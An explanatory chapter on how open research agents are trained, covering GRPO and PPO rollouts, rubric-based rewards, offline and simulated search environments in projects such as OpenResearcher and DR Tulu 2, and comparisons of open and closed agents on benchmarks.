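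## Open training of research agents

The other way to build an open research agent is to train the model itself. A team takes an open-weight model that can already read, write and call tools, and has it practise research until it searches well without step-by-step guidance. This takes far more data and computing power than writing a harness, but the team gets weights that no company can withdraw. In less than two years, open projects have gone from answering short factual questions using a stored copy of Wikipedia to doing research tasks that can take over 100 tool calls.

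### How a model learns to search

Most of these projects use reinforcement learning, which starts with questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* describes how StepFun made some of its questions. StepFun started from a little-known entry in a public database of linked facts and collected 10 to 40 connected entries. Because such databases can be wrong or out of date, it checked each link with a new web search. A language model then wrote a question that described the entries vaguely, so that answering it took several searches. StepFun discarded any question that QwQ-32B, a model with the same base as its own, could answer in a simple harness.

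The model then attempts each question several times. In each attempt, called a *rollout*, the model reasons, calls a tool and reads the result, repeating these steps until it gives an answer. Some rollouts on a question can succeed while others fail. In *OpenResearcher*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B 16 times on each of about 6,000 questions. It was right in 56.7% of the rollouts, but it answered 79.2% of the questions correctly at least once.

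Scoring is simple when a question has one right answer. The rollout gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches and 0 if it doesn't. Scoring a long report requires a rubric and a language model to apply it.

The last step is to update the model, after which the cycle starts again. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each rollout with the others on the same question. It gives each rollout an *advantage*:

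advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model makes four rollouts and only the first finds the right answer. The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √((0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4) = 0.433.

| Rollout | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | +1.73 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

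The update makes the text of the first rollout more likely and the text of the other three less likely. If three of the four had been right, each of those three would have had an advantage of only +0.58, and the wrong one −1.73. Unusual results therefore have the strongest effect on the update.

If all four rollouts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This is one reason teams put so much effort into getting question difficulty right. In the OpenResearcher data, gpt-oss-120B nearly always failed on more than 20% of the questions and nearly always succeeded on about 30%. Li and colleagues didn't use reinforcement learning, but if they had trained gpt-oss-120B with it, about half of their questions would have been of little use.

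The update applies to the model's reasoning, queries and answer, but not to the web pages, which the model didn't write. In the basic version, every word in a rollout gets the same advantage. If the model makes nine good searches but misreads one page and so answers wrongly, the update discourages the good searches along with the mistake. The model therefore needs many rollouts to learn which steps helped.

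StepFun used an older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which usually uses a second model to predict the expected reward instead of comparing rollouts in a group. PPO also limits how much each update can change the model being trained.

Teams can also use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate recorded runs, often from a stronger model. This is a form of distillation, and the trained model can reproduce the stronger model's behavior even if no one knows how the stronger model learned it.

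### From short answers to long reports

Search-R1 (Jin and colleagues, 2025) is an early example of open training, and *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) treats it as a representative baseline for reinforcement learning in this field. According to *DeepStress* (2026), the released version is based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and trained on two public question sets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Training rewarded correct answers in the right format. The agent searched a stored copy of Wikipedia, so it didn't depend on a commercial search service. But its rollouts had two to five turns, far fewer than a deep research agent needs.

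Cognitive Kernel-Pro (Fang and colleagues, 2025) combines a harness with a method for training models to run in it. Li and colleagues list it among the projects that explore new training algorithms and ways of managing memory. They add that most open agents still rely on commercial services to search the live web.

Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch, with 30 billion parameters, is one of the agents trained with a commercial search service. Alibaba generated practice tasks automatically and used them in several stages of training, ending with reinforcement learning. It released the weights but, according to The Decoder's *OpenSeeker's open-source approach aims to break up the data monopoly*, not the training data.

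These projects mainly rewarded short answers, which isn't enough to teach a model to write a good report. In November 2025, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute, released the first DR Tulu to try to fix this. Ai2's paper *DR Tulu* (2025) presents it as an open recipe for training agents to write long, cited answers.

A rubric that a language model writes from memory can't include anything that happened after that model's training. A fixed rubric can also stop being informative, because if all four reports in a group meet a criterion, it adds the same amount to every reward and doesn't affect the advantages. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics for Deep Research* describes Ai2's solution, which updates the rubrics during training. New criteria come from what the agent finds in its searches and from differences between its answers to the same question.

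DR Tulu went through supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO with these rubrics. Ai2's *DR Tulu 8B* gives seven benchmark scores for each stage. The average was 38.6 for the original Qwen3-8B with the same search tools, 56.0 after supervised fine-tuning and 63.7 after reinforcement learning. About 70% of the gain therefore came from supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning with the evolving rubrics added almost eight points.

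DR Tulu still depended on outside companies for search, and Ai2 spent around $5,000 on search fees per training run. People who use the finished agent need search services too. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) ran DR Tulu with Serper for web search, Semantic Scholar for papers and Jina for reading pages, and ran Tongyi DeepResearch with Serper and Jina.

StepFun also trained its agent to write reports, but generated the rubric before the user's request. A language model drafted a hidden task summary and a detailed rubric, then wrote a request to fit them. StepFun discarded any example in which the request changed a criterion's role, for instance from an explicit requirement to an implied one.

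Grading every report with a large model would have been too expensive, so StepFun trained a smaller judge. The judge originally had three options for each criterion: fully met, partly met or not met. Strong models and human experts often disagreed about "partly met", so StepFun counted it as a failure when the criterion described a desirable feature and as a violation when it described a fault. This made the reward more consistent, but a report got no credit for a nearly complete argument.

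StepFun had the agent use live tools during reinforcement learning, and saved money by reusing stored search results when the agent repeated a query. Before that, it had trained the model on 150 billion tokens of material such as encyclopedias, academic articles and reasoning examples. The average score on three tests was still rising at the end of this earlier stage. Few university labs could afford to repeat that stage, even with all of the data, much of which is StepFun's own.

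### OpenResearcher: research without the live web

Li and colleagues wanted long example runs that other researchers could reproduce, which is difficult when search results keep changing. They took about 6,000 questions from an existing dataset and used Serper once to collect 10,000 documents that supported the answers, including both the question and its answer in the search query. They then mixed these documents with 15 million ordinary web pages from FineWeb.

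From then on, everything ran offline. gpt-oss-120B could search the collection, open a document, or find an exact phrase in it, but it didn't have the answers. It produced more than 97,000 usable runs, some with over 100 tool calls. Li and colleagues estimate that the 5.76 million searches would have cost $5,760 with Serper or $28,800 with a more expensive service.

Training a 30-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA on about 55,000 of the successful runs took about eight hours on eight GPUs, not counting the work of generating the runs. The model's score on BrowseComp-Plus, the version of BrowseComp with a fixed document collection, rose from 20.8% to 54.8%. The training also helped on the live web, where the agent scored 26.3% on BrowseComp and 64.1% on GAIA.

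The supporting documents were essential. When Li and colleagues repeated the process without them in the collection, the trained model scored only 6.35% on BrowseComp-Plus, well below its score before training. Without these documents, gpt-oss-120B still answered 43.8% of the training questions correctly, probably because it remembered some answers or found them in other pages. A student model trained to imitate those runs would have seen many searches that had little to do with the final answer.

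Whether the training runs ended in correct answers mattered much less. A model trained only on failed runs scored 55.1%, about the same as one trained only on successful runs. A failed run can still contain good searches and sensible decisions about which pages to open. No outsider could do this experiment with OpenAI's or Google's agent, because it requires control over the training data.

OpenResearcher's model learned much of its skill from a teacher model, gpt-oss-120B. With the same three tools, the teacher scored 62.2% on BrowseComp-Plus, about seven points more than the student. OpenAI released the teacher's weights, but not the data used to train it to search. OpenResearcher is therefore an open method for transferring a skill that comes partly from closed training.

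### DR Tulu 2

On December 1, 2026, Ai2 released DR Tulu 2, a model with four billion parameters, half as many as the first DR Tulu. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues describe training it from Qwen3.5-4B using only reinforcement learning, without example runs from a teacher.

The main advance is DR-Anything, software that builds the questions, the grading criteria and the search environment together. It needs a collection of documents and as few as 100 starting points, or *seeds*, such as company names or user questions.

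Suppose the collection contains company filings and the seed is one company's name. An existing deep research agent explores the filings and gathers evidence, perhaps about how the company refinanced a loan. It uses this evidence to write a question and a *verifier*, the standard for grading answers. The model being trained gets the question but not the evidence.

DR-Anything then predicts what an agent might search for while working on the question. It runs these queries on the web once and stores the pages. Some pages help answer the question, and others are distractors that a real search might also return. The model can therefore follow a wrong lead and find believable pages there, as it could on the live web.

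During training, the model searches only a stored collection of pages. According to Goodtech's *DR Tulu 2*, the collection's index uses BM25 word matching, and the model can examine pages with text commands such as `grep`, which finds lines containing a phrase. Chen and colleagues built three such environments, covering the general web, financial filings and scientific literature.

Storing the pages made searching much cheaper and faster:

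| | Live web | Simulated environment | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search fees | $4,548 | $17.52 | 260-fold |
| Average wait for searches per rollout | 186 seconds | 0.8 seconds | 233-fold |

The remaining $17.52 paid for collecting the pages. Goodtech describes the result as a 250-fold cut in the cost of training, but these figures cover only search fees, not GPUs. The shorter waits also matter, because GPUs can sit idle until search results arrive. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* estimates that a training run can involve 10 million queries. At Ai2's assumed limit of 300 live search requests a second, those queries would take more than nine hours, however many GPUs a team had.

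Because searches were this cheap, Ai2 could train DR Tulu 2 on longer rollouts, with up to 150 tool calls and 128,000 tokens of text in each. Earlier open agents trained with 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, and some with as few as ten tool calls.

DR Tulu 2 averaged 49.3 on ten benchmarks. The best earlier open research agent, Tongyi DeepResearch with an extra model to summarise pages, averaged 39.6 despite being more than seven times as large. Chen and colleagues report that DR Tulu 2 set a record for open research agents on nine of the ten benchmarks. It scored 44.6% on BrowseComp, 57.8% on a financial search benchmark and 39.0% on a scientific research benchmark.

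Qwen3.5-397B, a general open-weight model almost 100 times larger, still scored 0.9 points higher on average. Specialised training therefore let a small model nearly match a very large one at a much lower running cost, but it didn't produce the best open model for research.

Training in new fields also seems to have helped the model with other kinds of research. Ai2 trained it first on general web questions, then on science, and then on finance. Its average score rose after both the science and finance training, with gains on tests outside those fields.

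### From stored pages to the live web

Chen and colleagues found no *sim-to-real gap*, the loss of performance that occurs when a model learns habits from stored pages that don't work on the real web. They trained one version of the model in their simulated environments and another with live search, then tested both on the live web. The untrained model scored 27.5%, the version trained on live search 35.4% and the version trained in simulation 38.2%. The 2.8-point lead is too small to show that simulation is better in general, but there is no sign that training in simulation hurt performance.

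Chen and colleagues acknowledge that earlier agents trained on stored pages often did worse than those trained with live search. The table shows mixed results from other projects. *SearchGym* (2026) reports scores for two versions of ASearcher, another open agent, and *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) compares live search with search results generated by a language model.

| Comparison | Test | Trained in simulation | Trained on the live web |
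|---|---|---|---|
| ASearcher | GAIA | 26.2 | 38.8 |
| ASearcher | xbench-DeepSearch | 43.0 | 32.0 |
| *Qwen-AgentWorld* | WideSearch | 50.3 | 45.6 |
| DR Tulu 2 | Questions in three fields | 38.2 | 35.4 |

ASearcher scored almost 13 points higher on GAIA when trained on the live web, but 11 points higher on xbench-DeepSearch when trained on stored pages. Each test had only about 100 questions, so either difference could plausibly be due to chance. *SearchGym* trained its own agent in a more realistic simulation and beat the web-trained ASearcher on both tests, though by only 3.9 points on GAIA, or about four questions.

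*ProMMSearchAgent* (2026) trained agents to search with images as well as text. The version trained on live search was only 1.88% more accurate across five tests than the one trained in a local simulator, and its training took 13 times as long. *VideoResearchAgent* (2026) also used a local simulator, for research with online videos, and raised a small model's accuracy from 30.0% to 40.5%.

The size of the gap probably depends on how the team builds the environment. A fixed copy of Wikipedia won't contain the evidence for many research questions. When Chen and colleagues kept the questions the same but added pages collected by DR-Anything, the model did better than with a fixed collection. OpenResearcher's failure without its supporting documents also suggests that the choice of documents matters.

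Search results that are too helpful can also teach an agent to search less thoroughly. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the simulated results deliberately left out details, so the agent learned to open more pages, going from 2.5 to 4.0 per rollout. The agent trained on live search went from 2.5 to 1.5 because the short extracts were often enough. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that a model trained with a weaker search tool searched more persistently, and was more accurate on the live web, than one trained with a stronger tool. A good training environment may therefore need to be somewhat harder to search than the real web.

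Closed companies may be moving in the same direction for other reasons. *OpenAI Built a Giant Fake Internet for Its Agents to Use* (Pearl, 2026) reports that OpenAI now thinks companies should train frontier models without internet access.

### How open the systems are

A simulated environment makes an agent more open as well as cheaper to train. The first DR Tulu paper describes its agent as fully open, but the agent learned from live search results that nobody can recreate. Another team could use the same data and code and still train a somewhat different model. OpenResearcher and DR Tulu 2 largely avoid this problem by including the stored pages used in training.

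The table uses the stricter standard, which includes the training environment. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a study of rubric-based training, notes that WebExplorer was released without training code or data.

| System | What is public | What is closed or borrowed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | Weights, code, questions and Wikipedia pages | Qwen2.5 as the starting model | Fully open |
| WebExplorer | Weights | Training data and code, live search | Open-weight |
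| Tongyi DeepResearch | Weights | Training data, live search | Open-weight |
| First DR Tulu | Weights, data and code | Live search, Qwen3-8B as the starting model | Fully open except for the search environment |
| Step-DeepResearch | A detailed report and a code repository | Much of the training data, live search | Not fully open |
| OpenResearcher | Weights, example runs, code and stored pages | NVIDIA's starting model, gpt-oss-120B as the teacher | Fully open |
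| DR Tulu 2 | Weights, data, code and three environments | Qwen3.5-4B as the starting model | Fully open |

The Decoder describes another open project, OpenSeeker, which released its model, code and data. It used only 11,700 training examples and one training run, and got results comparable to those of Alibaba's agents.

Even the fully open systems build on models that are not fully open. Alibaba hasn't published the training data for the Qwen models that Search-R1 and DR Tulu 2 started from. Researchers can repeat everything Ai2 did to turn Qwen3.5-4B into a research agent, but they can't check what the model had already learned. It scored 27.5% before Ai2's training, so it could already do some research.

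DR Tulu 2 learned without a teacher's example runs, but it still relied on another model, since an existing agent wrote its training questions. Its makers control the search tool only during training. Once trained, it needs a live search service to answer questions about current events.

### The gap between open and closed agents

DR Tulu 2's 44.6% on BrowseComp is still about seven points below the 51.5% that OpenAI reported for its first deep research agent in early 2025. The gap with today's products is almost certainly larger, because OpenAI and Google have since upgraded the models behind their agents. But DR Tulu 2 is a very small model, so the comparison reflects model size as well as training quality.

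OpenResearcher looks stronger against closed models than it is. Li and colleagues report that its 54.8% on BrowseComp-Plus beats GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, none of which scored above 37%. Their table omits o3 and GPT-5, which scored 63.5% and 70.1% in the benchmark's original tests with the same search method. Those two models saw only short extracts from documents, while OpenResearcher could open the documents, so their real lead may be wider.

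Open agents do better on report quality, at least against older products. StepFun's agent roughly matched the OpenAI and Google agents on ResearchRubrics, which has 101 tasks with 20 to 43 expert-written criteria each. StepFun trained its agent to satisfy rubrics, so this kind of test could overstate the quality of its reports. But human experts also rated its reports close to OpenAI's and Google's on StepFun's own set of Chinese tasks, which makes the result more convincing.

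In November 2025, Ai2 reported that an updated DR Tulu matched or beat Gemini 3 Pro on its main benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro was only one part of Google's Deep Research, so this result doesn't show that DR Tulu matched the whole agent. The companies have since replaced the agents and models in both comparisons, so neither comparison shows how open agents compare with the products on sale in late 2026.

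It is plausible that the gap is smaller on reports than on BrowseComp. An agent gets no credit on a BrowseComp question if it misses the one fact required, but a report can earn most of its points from well-known sources and clear writing even if the agent missed an important document. BrowseComp scores are therefore more relevant to readers who need an agent to find obscure information.

Open projects can make their own comparisons fairer. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* put GPT-5.4 in DR Tulu's harness, with the same search tools and the same limit of 15 tool calls, so any difference in results must come mainly from the models. Comparisons with complete commercial products can be expensive. *DEEPRUBRIC* ran the closed agents on their default settings and, because of the cost, cut some tests to 100 questions.

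None of these projects has rebuilt a closed agent. Like OpenAI, they used reinforcement learning and rubrics, but they had to invent their own tasks, rubrics and rewards. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) cites OpenAI's system card as an early example of rubric-based training and treats DR Tulu's evolving rubrics as a separate development. The open agents are much less like Claude Research, which uses a lead agent and subagents. StepFun, for example, deliberately uses a single agent.

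Open projects have reached some of the same abilities as closed commercial agents, using methods that may or may not resemble the companies' own. Open training also lets researchers test what causes an agent's behavior. They can now remove the supporting documents, weaken the search tool or train only on failures, and measure how the agent changes.
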